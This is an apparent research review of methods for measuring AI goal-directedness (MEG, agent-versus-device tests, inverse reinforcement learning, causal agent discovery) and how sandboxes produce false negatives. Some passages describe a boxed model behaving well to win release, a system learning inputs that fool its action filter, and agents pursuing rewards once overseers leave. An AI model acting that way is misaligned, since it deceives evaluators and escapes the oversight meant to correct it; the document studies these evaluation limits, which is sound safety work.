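Another option is to score the system on something it can still affect. One of the paper's theorems covers cases where a decision influences a distant target only through some nearer variables. In these cases, the system scores at least as high for the nearer variables as for the distant target, so an agent with plans for next week should show some sign of them tomorrow. This can help an evaluator who sees only what happens inside a sandbox, but not if the sandbox cuts the link to the outside. The score for the distant target is then zero, and the theorem guarantees only that the score for the nearer variables is zero or more.

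On the treadmill, the mouse's most immediate effect is on the direction the belt turns. If the target is the belt's direction and the cheese's position, the hungry mouse gets the maximum score of 0.69. But so does a mouse that always runs left, because some utility function favours a belt that turns to the right. The belt's direction is practically a copy of the mouse's action, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the analyst allows enough utility functions. They therefore see little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes.

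This is a problem for tightly boxed language models. If a model can only write text that nobody reads, every policy scores zero for goals in the outside world, and every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goals about the text itself. To learn anything, the evaluator needs a target between these extremes, such as the files in a sandbox, where the model can affect the outcome but not easily.

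MacDermott and colleagues hoped to extend MEG to utility functions that take a neural network's hidden states as input. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since done something similar in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, although they don't calculate MEG. They ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b through 200 attempts at a grid world where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated from the model's internal activations how much it valued each state, then used a Boltzmann policy to predict which of four directions it would choose. A uniform guess would be right 25 per cent of the time. The fitted values predicted 29.2 per cent of unseen actions when the model had to act before it could reason, and 45.2 per cent after it had reasoned. The same method recovered considerably more structure when fitted to a planner's optimal moves, which suggests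 that the activations contained information that the model's choices didn't reflect. The lower accuracy without reasoning also suggests that preventing a system from thinking can make it look less goal-directed, even when all its actions are available.

### Crediting a system with actions it lacks

The opposite error occurs when the analyst doesn't know about a constraint. Suppose the left end of the corridor is bricked up, so the mouse can only go right, but the analyst still lists "left" and "right" as its options. If the cheese is always on the right, the mouse reaches it every time. The best predictor gives "right" a probability of 1, the uniform guess gives it ½, and the mouse scores the full 0.69. A mouse with no interest in cheese, or a toy mouse on a rail, would get the same score.

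Varying the cheese's position exposes the mistake. If the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or right, the mouse that can only go right finds it half the time and scores zero. If the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, the mouse scores 0.37, so partial randomisation removes only part of the error. But even full randomisation fails if the analyst tests a different goal, such as being at the right-hand end, for which the mouse scores 0.69 wherever the cheese is.

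Overrides can cause this error in AI evaluations. If the analyst treats the commands that ran as the model's decisions, the model may score highly for a goal of being harmless. Using the commands the model proposed doesn't fully solve the problem. If the override never fails, the proposals don't affect whether harm occurs, so the model scores zero for a goal of causing harm, however consistently it proposes harmful commands. As with the treadmill, the analyst would have to calculate what the proposals would have done without the override.

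### Experiments in a world with a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than its chosen action would take it. The agent receives +10 in the goal square, −10 in a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

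In the first experiment, the agent followed the best policy except for a fixed share of moves, which it made at random. With 10 per cent random moves, it scored 2.4 nats for the environment's own reward. At 50 per cent it scored 0.20, and from 70 per cent onwards it stayed below 0.01. The search over unknown utility functions gave higher scores for the same behaviour, at 26.1, 2.9 and about 0.1 respectively. So at 10 per cent, some other goal predicted the agent's moves far better than the goal its policy was designed for. This is probably because the agent moved at random as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, whereas an agent trying to avoid the cliff would make fewer mistakes there. Testing only for the intended goal could therefore miss a lot of organised behaviour.

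The second experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent followed an optimal policy each time.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score from searching for a goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward roughly halves, although it rises slightly at the last step. The paper's explanation is that when more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The formula log(n/k) expresses the same idea for a single choice. The scores from the search stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. It therefore looks like an agent that wants only those squares, and fewer policies would reach them so reliably.

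With one goal square, the search averaged 34.3, although the true reward scores 37.8 and a good enough search should have scored at least that high. The lower-bound problem therefore arises even in a world of only 40 squares. The authors call these experiments preliminary and expect that the calculation may be intractable in much larger settings.

### The missing cheese, the stone and the black hole

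Rajcic and Søgaard challenge MEG with three variations on the mouse example. In the first, there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and a mouse that wanders about can't be told apart from one that is looking for cheese. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it makes any agent goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. That objection may be fair to a loose verbal definition, but the formula gives this mouse a score of zero, because it subtracts the score of a uniform guess and the optimal policy here does no better than chance.

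Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) encounter the same problem in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, which studies when a group counts as a single agent. Under their basic definition, anything is an agent if its utility function is constant, since every action is then optimal. Such a description is uninformative, although it makes no false predictions. They therefore call something a "non-trivial" agent only if its behaviour also differs between at least two possible settings of its surroundings. Whether the mouse qualifies depends on which settings the analyst includes, and it has little chance if the model covers only corridors without cheese.

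Rajcic and Søgaard's second example replaces the mouse with a stone that craves cheese but can't move. They accept that MEG may already handle this case. If "stay" is the stone's only action, it scores zero, like any system without options. But if the analyst lists "left", "right" and "stay", the stone scores 1.10 for wanting to be where it is, which is the problem Dennett raised with his lectern. It also scores 0.41 for avoiding the cheese, because it never takes the one action of the three that would reach it. A living mouse that stays put because a cat is always beside the cheese gets the same two scores.

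In the third example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result depends on how one formalises the situation, since the mouse's choices could lead to different states with the same utility. This makes no difference for a fixed utility function, because all policies are equally good and the mouse scores zero even if it can choose its route into the hole. Their point is stronger when the goal is unknown. If the analyst includes the route in the goal, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 for wanting to fall in from the left.

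In a world without cheese, zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get. Their best objection, made in a footnote, is that a score of zero therefore shows only that the mouse's MEG is zero, not that the mouse lacks the goal.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as a measure of evidence, which leads to the same conclusion. Evidence from free choices accumulates, so even the clumsy mouse, with 0.19 nats per run, will eventually convince an observer that it has a goal. A mouse on a treadmill adds none, so after a thousand runs the observer knows no more about its preferences about cheese than at the start. If MEG measures evidence, the theorem about blocked effects proves only that a goal beyond the system's influence can't show up in the score, not that the system lacks it.

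MEG also describes behaviour only in the situations a system actually encounters, as the paper acknowledges. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores, for instance because a different first move leads them to different parts of the environment. A sandbox can likewise change a single policy's score by keeping it away from situations in which its goal would matter. The paper suggests that deliberately changing the environment, as the causal test does, and computing MEG under those changes might distinguish a system's true goals from ones that merely fit its behaviour in one setting, but it leaves this to future work.

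## Bayesian tests and reward inference when few choices are free

MEG compares how well a goal predicts behaviour with how well random choice does, but many things without goals are also easy to predict. A clockwork mouse that turns right at every wall is far more predictable than random choice. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) therefore tests the hypothesis that a system has a goal against the hypothesis that it follows a fixed rule, which is harder to beat than random choice. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes the system has a goal and tries to infer it. Both methods learn from choices that could have gone another way, and a sandbox may leave very few of those.

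### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues define a device as a system described by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent as a system described by the function it optimises. An observer can describe any system in both ways, so the question is which description predicts it better. Newton's laws predict the curved path of a falling stone, but saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain that path. Both descriptions fit a thermostat about equally well. The neural network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is simpler to describe by its goal, winning at Go, than by its rule, which is a huge list of numbers.

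The test starts by giving each description a probability of ½. It then works out how probable the system's actions would be if it were a device, averaged over a whole class of rules, and if it were an agent, averaged over a set of goals. Calling these averages D and G, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

An agent in this test takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε, and some other action with probability ε. The test averages over every value of ε from 0 to 1, so it also includes agents that often make mistakes.

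In principle, the class of devices could include every computer program, with more weight on shorter ones. But a program could then imitate any agent by including a planner, which adds only a fixed length to the program. Evidence for agency could never exceed a limit set by that added length, however long anyone watched the system. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for their running time, and their experiments use a much smaller class of devices.

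In those experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible rules. The experimenters steered the triangle along various paths and calculated how well the agent and device descriptions predicted each one. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

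| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours agency by about 940 to 1. The roundabout path favours it by nearly 100,000 to 1, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and even a clumsy route to it takes many good moves. Random moves fit neither description well, and under the test the probability that they came from an agent is 8 per cent.

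The test identifies the path with a change of goal as an agent's only when it allows agents to change goals. Otherwise, the figure for the agent description rises from 30.3 to 92.1, and the test favours the device description. So a test that defines agents too narrowly can miss an agent even when nothing constrains it.

### Ten choices, eight of them forced

A simplified case, not from the paper, shows how a sandbox affects this kind of test. Suppose an evaluator thinks one system in a hundred is an agent, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. Each choice has two options. An agent always takes the better one, and a device picks at random.

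As with MEG, each free choice of the better option doubles the odds of agency. After ten such choices the odds are 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91 per cent.

If a sandbox forces eight of the ten choices, an agent and a device would both be certain to make those eight, so they leave the odds unchanged. The two free choices raise the odds to 4 to 99, a probability of about 4 per cent. An evaluator who labels anything above 50 per cent an agent will therefore call the same system an agent outside the sandbox and a non-agent inside it.

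The forced choices provided no evidence, so the low figure comes almost entirely from the prior. The two free choices raised the probability of agency from 1 per cent to 4. With the even prior that Orseau and colleagues use, the same two choices would give 80 per cent. Two evaluators could therefore apply opposite labels to the same log. They would agree on the factor by which the behaviour changed the odds, so that factor is more useful to report than a label.

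In this example, a system needs seven free choices to pass 50 per cent. Four sandbox sessions with two free choices each would be enough, as long as each session presents a fresh decision. If the sandbox forces every choice, adding sessions will not help.

This assumes that the evaluator knows which choices were forced. Suppose an overseer replaces some of the system's choices with the worse option, and the log records them as the system's own. An agent that always takes the better option could not have produced that log, so the probability of agency falls to zero. Allowing for mistakes, as Orseau and colleagues do, would keep the probability above zero, but the replaced choices would still count against agency.

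### When a simple rule predicts as well as a goal

The same calculation can be put in terms of data compression. Recording a choice between two equally likely options takes one bit. If the system always takes the option that better serves its goal, stating the goal makes it unnecessary to record the choices. Prior odds of 1 to 99 correspond to using about 6.6 bits to state the goal, so stating it shortens the description of ten free choices but not of two. Kenton and colleagues object to *Agents and Devices* on these grounds. If a system makes only a single two-way decision, its behaviour already has a very short description, and no goal can make it shorter.

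Repeating the decision helps less than the simplified case suggests, because real devices need not act at random. Suppose a mouse in an open corridor goes to the cheese ten times out of ten, with the cheese on each side five times, and a device's rule can depend on where the cheese is. Under the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, an agent that wants cheese would do this with probability 1/11, averaged over all levels of skill, and the devices would do it with probability 1/36. The odds in favour of agency are only about 3.3 to 1, compared with 1,024 to 1 against a random device, because a device can follow the simple rule "go to the side with the cheese". After a hundred perfect runs, the odds are still only about 26 to 1.

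A goal has a bigger advantage over a rule in a varied world, because the rule needs a separate instruction for each situation and one goal covers them all. A sandbox that presents only a few situations therefore makes agents harder to distinguish from devices, even if every choice is free.

Effect blocking is a bigger problem for this test. Suppose the same mouse is on a treadmill and still runs towards the cheese all ten times. The devices predict this as well as before. But an agent that knows the belt will keep it in place has nothing to gain from either direction, so the test models its choices as random, and the probability that it makes these ten moves is at most 1/1,024. The probability of agency drops from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent or less. MEG would give this mouse a zero, which can be read as a lack of evidence, but this test counts the mouse's persistence as evidence against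 its wanting cheese.

The problem is the assumption that the mouse knows how the treadmill works. The grid-world version of the framework in *Agents and Devices* assumes that the agent knows the map, but the general framework allows an agent to be uncertain or wrong about its environment. A fuller test could therefore consider a mouse that wants cheese and mistakes the belt for solid ground.

A later test has a similar weakness. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) compare the probability of getting a policy by optimising a randomly chosen reward with the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. They trained classifiers to estimate this ratio in 10,000 artificial worlds, each with ten states and four actions. The most informative feature was whether the policy took self-loops, actions that leave a system where it is. Policies that scored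 as more goal-directed took fewer self-loops and reached more states. A treadmill turns every action into a self-loop, so a classifier trained on freely moving systems would probably give a system confined to one a low score, whatever its goals.

### Goals that fit any behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, raise a more general problem for identifying agents by their behaviour. They model a system as a process that takes inputs and produces outputs, possibly at random. To attribute a goal and beliefs to the system, an observer imagines an environment for it and adds a success signal that it can't see. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would have a higher chance of at least one success in that environment. The imagined environment represents what the system believes, so it can differ from the real one.

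Every system has at least one permissible attribution, although it may be trivial. If the system is deterministic, there is also an attribution for which its behaviour is the only optimal one. The observer need only imagine an environment in which any departure from that behaviour makes success impossible. This is a mathematical version of Dennett's lectern example. The paper calls the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and cites *Agents and Devices* as an approach that has to overcome it.

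Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only four goals, none of which is "run in circles". This works, but the analyst has to supply the list of goals because it can't be derived from the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet rank attributions, and they doubt that the trivial ones would often be useful.

The framework also covers systems with only one possible action, because the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), requires only that the set of actions be finite and non-empty. Such a system has only one possible policy, which is therefore the best policy for every goal in every environment. The framework thus permits every attribution of goals and beliefs to the system rather than classifying it as a non-agent, but this is as uninformative as permitting none. This agrees with Dennett's point about thermostats,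 that the fewer links a system has to the world, the more interpretations fit it.

The treadmill makes no difference here, because the framework ignores the real environment. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese behaves optimally for an imagined corridor with a solid floor, so an observer may say that it wants the cheese and wrongly believes it can get there. But the framework assumes that the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. A fixed sandbox breaks this assumption, because it supplies only some inputs. If a model has never received a message saying that it has internet access, the evaluator doesn't know how it would respond to one, and attributions that fit the log equally well may imply different responses.

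### Working out the reward

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), describes all the rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition, which must hold for every action a:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state. P_a contains the probabilities of moving between states under action a, and P_π contains the corresponding probabilities when the system follows its policy. I is the identity matrix, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The condition means the system could not do better by switching to a for one step and then returning to its policy.

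If every reward is zero, the left side is zero and any policy passes. More observation never rules this reward out, because a system that is indifferent to everything could behave in any way, including exactly like one that wants cheese. Amin and Singh accept this, and require a method to give the right answer only for systems whose reward varies between states. Reward inference therefore can't establish that a system has a goal.

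A constraint can also make every reward fit. On the treadmill all actions have the same result, so P_π equals P_a, the first bracket is zero, and any R passes. The same happens if the system has only one action. An algorithm that has to return a single reward then uses its tie-breaking rule. The standard rule favours rewards that make the chosen actions clearly better than the alternatives, and penalises large rewards. On a treadmill no reward makes one action better than another, so only the penalty affects the choice. The algorithm will return zero everywhere if zero is allowed, and an evaluator who concludes from this that the system wants nothing has a false negative.

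### Choosing the environments

For systems that do have a varying reward and behave optimally, Amin and Singh show that an observer who can choose the environments can work out the reward as precisely as they like. (Adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number changes no decision, so those differences don't matter.)

The method first lets the system stay in one state or move to another, to find out which it values more. One experiment can run many of these comparisons at once and halve the number of candidates for the best state. After finding the best and worst states, the observer lets the system choose between staying in a third state and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. The observer then adjusts the odds until the system switches, which shows how much it values the third state. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of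 the number of states divided by the permitted error.

An observer who can only move walls around a maze can learn a good deal about what an agent values. Suppose an agent takes the shortest path to a square x and passes through a square y on the way. It might value only x, or it might also value y a little. Rearranging the walls can show that y is attractive, and a further rearrangement can show that the agent prefers y if x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four. Amin and Singh simulated mazes of 100 squares, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Of 1,300 analyses that each used a single maze, even the best had an error above 5 for at least one square.

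Evaluators can run a model a thousand times in a fixed sandbox and vary its tasks, but if no task lets it choose between finishing its work and copying itself to an outside server, they can't measure how much it values the copy. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds conditions under which two experts with the same reward, acting in sufficiently different environments, reveal that reward up to a constant. It suggests that a single expert in a changing environment would do as well. But two sandboxes that both block the internet don't differ in the respect that matters for a goal involving the internet. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers a practical approach, in which an observer chooses a sequence of environments for the expert to act in.

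### Systems that choose badly

These results depend on the system choosing well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split a policy into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. A mouse that always goes to the cheese may want it and choose the best action, or may want to avoid it and always choose the worst one.

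Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations of a system's behaviour are among the simplest, so preferring the simplest explanation does not settle the matter. One such explanation combines a reward of zero with an "indifferent" planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward. Another gives the system a reward for doing exactly what it does. Reversing both the reward and the planner in an explanation leaves it about equally simple. They also argue that sensible explanations are more complex, but only qualitatively, since nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". They conclude that observers need assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they can't get from the behaviour itself, and that watching the system in more environments may not remove the ambiguity.

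Confusing a reward with its opposite would be disastrous for someone trying to learn what people want in order to help them. It matters less to an evaluator who wants to know what a system will do, because the cheese-lover and the perfectly incompetent cheese-hater behave identically everywhere. The evaluator's problem is with explanations that predict the same behaviour inside the sandbox but different behaviour outside it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the full policy, so the ambiguity they describe remains even with perfect data. An evaluator who sees the system only in a sandbox doesn't know the full policy, and so is also uncertain about what the system would do in situations that never arose.

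Assuming rationality is also riskier when few choices are free. An analyst who overlooks a constraint and assumes the system is competent will mistake the effects of the constraint for preferences.

### Predicting what happens outside the box

An evaluator might try only to predict what the system will do in a new setting, without identifying its goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much past behaviour can help with this prediction. They assume that the system maximises its expected utility according to some internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in the setting where observers have watched it. The observers don't know the rest of the model.

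In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and its developers want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Blood pressure affects recovery, but some hidden factor may influence both, so the old data don't settle which treatment the AI would prefer for the new patients. Its preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is the difference in the chance of recovery that it expects from them. The lowest value compatible with the data is:

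P₁(level, recovery) + P₀(level, no recovery) − 1

The first term is the probability that a patient has the relevant blood pressure and recovers under treatment 1. The second is the probability that a patient has that blood pressure and does not recover under treatment 0. If the total is positive, the AI must prefer treatment 1. In the example, the total is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The same calculation with the treatments swapped gives −0.8, so observers can't rule out either choice.

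The total is positive only if the relevant blood pressure occurs in more than half the data, averaged over the two treatments. The same calculation applies if internet access replaces blood pressure and two things a model might do replace the treatments. In a sandbox without internet access, both probabilities are zero, so the lowest possible preference is −1, the same as with no data.

Removing options also breaks the paper's assumption that every decision appears in the data with positive probability. If a sandbox never lets the model run code, its log doesn't show what running code leads to. Watching the system in several environments, or knowing which causes have which effects, can narrow the range of possible preferences. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns only that something about its circumstances will change, and not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out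 any decision.

The calculations also require observers to see the utility the system is maximising, or at least something related to it. In a variant of the medical example, the AI maximises health by its own definition, which agrees with the measured one at least 90 per cent of the time when the measurement is good. The two lower limits then fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observers assume no relationship, both fall to −1. Scores on sandbox tasks may also be unrelated to what a model would maximise on the internet.

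## The causal test: would the system act differently if its actions had other effects?

Logs from a fixed sandbox show how a system behaves when its actions have one set of consequences. An experimenter can learn more by changing the consequences and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

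*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes this definition as functional, because it concerns what a system does and not whether it experiences anything. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, treat agency as goal-directedness, so on their reading a test for agents is also a test for goals. Kenton and colleagues likewise propose using adaptation to distinguish the outcomes a system aims at from those it merely affects.

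### Changing the ice and the cheese

In Kenton and colleagues' icy corridor, the mouse slips the wrong way with probability 0.25, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse can't see the cheese when it chooses, but it knows the odds. The model has three object-level variables: the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on its direct causes. The mechanism is the mouse's decision rule for the choice, the probability of slipping for the position, and the probability of the cheese being on each side for getting the cheese.

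Going right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time and going left 30 per cent. If the tester puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten, these figures swap and the mouse should go left. They also swap if the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four. If the tester makes both changes, they cancel out and the mouse should go right again. A clockwork mouse built to turn right will do so in all four cases.

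The test works only if the mouse can find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining that the mouse runs the corridor many times and learns from earlier runs. A change to a mechanism then applies to every run, and the tester records what the mouse does once it has finished learning. If the tester moves the cheese in a single run, without warning, the mouse has no chance to adapt its rule.

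### Telling goals from means

To test whether one variable influences another, the tester changes the first, holds everything else fixed and checks whether the second responds, repeating this for every setting of the fixed variables. In the icy corridor, the mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and the odds of the cheese being in each location. Two further checks show that the mouse cares about ice only because slipping can keep it from reaching the cheese.

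To tell a goal from a means, the tester can remove a variable's effects on everything else and check whether the rule still responds to that variable's mechanism. If cheese is handed out at random, regardless of where the mouse is standing, the mouse has no reason to care about its position and stops adapting to the ice, so position was only a means. Getting the cheese passes this check because it already affects nothing else in the model.

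The other check is whether the system stops responding to the odds when its choice has no effect. If a mouse ends up in the same place whatever it chooses, and it was choosing in order to get the cheese, it has no reason to choose differently when the odds change. A system that still changes its choice must be reacting to the odds for some other reason.

Kenton and colleagues call an influence between two mechanisms "terminal" if it passes both checks. Their algorithm labels a variable as a decision if a terminal influence enters its mechanism, and as a utility if one leaves it, so the tester doesn't need to know beforehand which variable is the decision or what the goal is.

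Kenton and colleagues apply the method to a system that recommends content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. Earlier work had concluded that such a system has no incentive to change its users' opinions. But developers usually build the user model from past clicks, so if people reacted differently to recommendations, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on users, which the diagram in the earlier work did not show.

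Sandbox results can serve as the control condition for this test, because an agent should stop adapting when its actions have no effect. We can't infer anything about the treadmill mouse's goals from its score of zero on MEG, but its failure to respond is half the evidence this test requires. Someone evaluating a tightly sandboxed system has already run the control condition and still needs to run the condition in which actions have effects.

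### What a sandbox does to the conditions for finding a decision

Kenton and colleagues give four conditions under which their algorithm will find a decision, and a sandbox can break any of them.

The model must include something the agent wants, or a step towards it. An evaluator who models only the inside of a sandbox leaves out any outside server the system might want to reach. If the model omits the real goal but includes its direct causes, the algorithm labels those causes as the goal. It could therefore label a network connection as the goal instead of the server, but the sandbox may have removed the connection too.

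The choice of variables also affects which things count as decisions. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a model that includes a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer and the correctness of its readings. In this model, the blueprint is a decision whose goal is correct readings. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if the modeller leaves out the readings, the thermometer becomes the goal. Abel and colleagues cite this dependence on variables in their argument about frames.

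The outcome must also matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. If a cat sits beside the cheese, the mouse may stay put whether its chance of getting the cheese is 30 per cent or 70. The test can therefore miss a restrained agent, because moving the cheese does not change the mouse's behaviour until the tester removes the cat or offers much more cheese.

The tester must be able to make a change that would alter the agent's best policy. For an agent with goals outside its sandbox, that change might be giving it a working internet connection, which sandbox rules often forbid.

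Lastly, the agent's policy must be able to respond to the change. A model won't use a network connection it hasn't detected, and it may avoid one that it classifies as a trap. In a system made of several parts, the tester may also be testing the wrong part. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system in which a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" chooses actions based on those predictions. If the tester keeps the critic's rule fixed, the actor doesn't respond to changes in how actions affect the world, because only the critic tracks those changes. An evaluator could make the same mistake by testing the part of an AI system that carries out plans while holding the planning part fixed.

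Even when all four conditions hold, the algorithm may also label some things as decisions when they are not. Kenton and colleagues need stronger assumptions to guarantee a fully correct result. The agent must respond optimally to every change and break ties consistently, and the tester must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way, which no sandbox allows.

Kenton and colleagues also assume that an agent's choices can affect its own goal, and they give an example where this fails. One agent's choice affects only a second agent's payoff, while the second agent's choice affects both payoffs. The first agent can still influence its own payoff, because the second will adapt to the first one's general policy. The algorithm does not detect this influence and labels the first agent's choice as a chance event. A boxed AI model could be in a similar position if its evaluators will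 decide whether to release it based on its general tendencies. No single action in the sandbox has any effect outside, but a policy of behaving well could get the model released. Kenton and colleagues leave agents that use this kind of influence to future work.

### Opening the doors before moving the cheese

Suppose the mouse's middle square has a shut door on each side. The mouse can still push left or right, but it stays where it is. The table gives its chances of getting the cheese, with the same ice as before.

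| Doors | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it goes right | Success if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Shut | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Open | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Open | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |

While the doors are shut, moving the cheese gives the mouse no reason to change its policy, so a tester who only moves the cheese will find no agent. But the definition covers what the mouse would do in all four rows, including the two with open doors, so the mouse counts as an agent even while it is shut in. The tester gets a false negative because the experiments never include opening the doors.

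After opening the doors, the tester also has to move the cheese. If the cheese is usually on the right, a mouse that goes right once the doors open may have been pushing at the right-hand door all along, for no particular reason.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure covers this because it tries every combination of settings, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A sandbox with ten separate restrictions, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. If the system can pursue a goal only when all ten restrictions are off, an evaluator who lifts them one at a time will run ten experiments and find no sign of the goal. It would be quicker to lift all ten together and then restore them one by one, but few evaluators could do that safely outside a simulation. MacDermott and colleagues consider the procedure theoretical rather than something to apply in practice.

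### Drawing a missing action as a filter

Now suppose bricks leave the mouse with "left" as its only action, so its decision rule can't change, whatever the tester does to the ice or the cheese. The mouse still met the definition of an agent when the doors were shut, but here it fails the definition itself, and no further experiment on the rest of the model will change that.

The answer does change if the modeller represents the restriction differently. Suppose the model has one variable for the way the mouse tries to go and another for the way it actually goes, given the bricks. The bricks are now a filter between the choice and the outcome. The tester can remove the filter, let the mouse learn that it is gone, and see whether its choices then follow the cheese, just as with the doors.

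Kenton and colleagues use this structure for a system whose actions a human can override, building on Langlois and Everitt's model of modified actions. Their diagram has a variable for the action after any human override, placed between the agent's decision and the next state of the world. An agent that knows how the human intervenes should take this into account, so its decision rule responds to the override mechanism. The algorithm then labels the agent's own choices as the decisions, rather than the human's replacements.

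Langlois and Everitt represent the removal of an action in the same form. Suppose a mouse's policy is to go right 80 per cent of the time, go left 15 per cent and stay put 5 per cent. If a filter forbids going right, they scale up the probabilities of going left and staying put to 75 and 25 per cent. Judging by its executed actions, the mouse then seems to prefer left.

A modeller can draw a filter in this way only if the system can make attempts for the filter to act on, such as a language model's request to open a browser it doesn't have. A game program that chooses from a menu of legal moves can't attempt an illegal one. An agent that knows about the filter may also stop trying, like Locke's man who never wills to fly. The tester may therefore record no attempts until they remove the filter and the agent learns that it is gone.

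Other agents keep adapting to rewards even when their choices have no effect, which is a problem for the check on blocked effects. Q-learning is a common algorithm that learns from experience how much reward each action leads to. Langlois and Everitt prove that, even with overrides, it aims at the policy that would be best without them. Suppose an overseer replaces all its choices with random actions. The algorithm can still learn from those actions which ones lead to reward, so its policy will change whenever the rewards change. Taken literally, the check then implies that the policy is not choosing for the sake of the reward, even though it would pursue the reward competently as soon as the overseer left.

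Methods that keep whichever policy gets the most reward, such as evolution strategies, take overrides into account and would pass the check. But they are also more likely to produce systems that work around their overseers. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which a system learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter on its actions. Developers who want a system to ignore its overseer may therefore prefer Q-learning, even though the resulting system is less likely to count as an agent under this test.

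A more basic objection from MacDermott and colleagues is that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. A diagram of the mouse can include mechanism variables or leave them out and still describe essentially the same situation. The algorithm finds an agent only when they are included, whereas MEG gives both diagrams the same score. MacDermott and colleagues also prefer a score to a yes-or-no verdict because they think agency comes in degrees.

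The purpose of the evaluation can guide this choice, as it can guide where to draw the boundary around a system. Evaluators should model a restriction as a mechanism if they might later lift it, and can treat it as a fixed fact if it is permanent.

### Frozen policies and language models

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt, Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

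Kenton and colleagues also conclude that most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, are not agents once training ends. The policy is then fixed, so if its actions begin to have different effects, it will carry on as before unless it is retrained. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy. They also conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* similarly recommends the word "policy" unless there is a specific reason to think that a particular policy is agentic.

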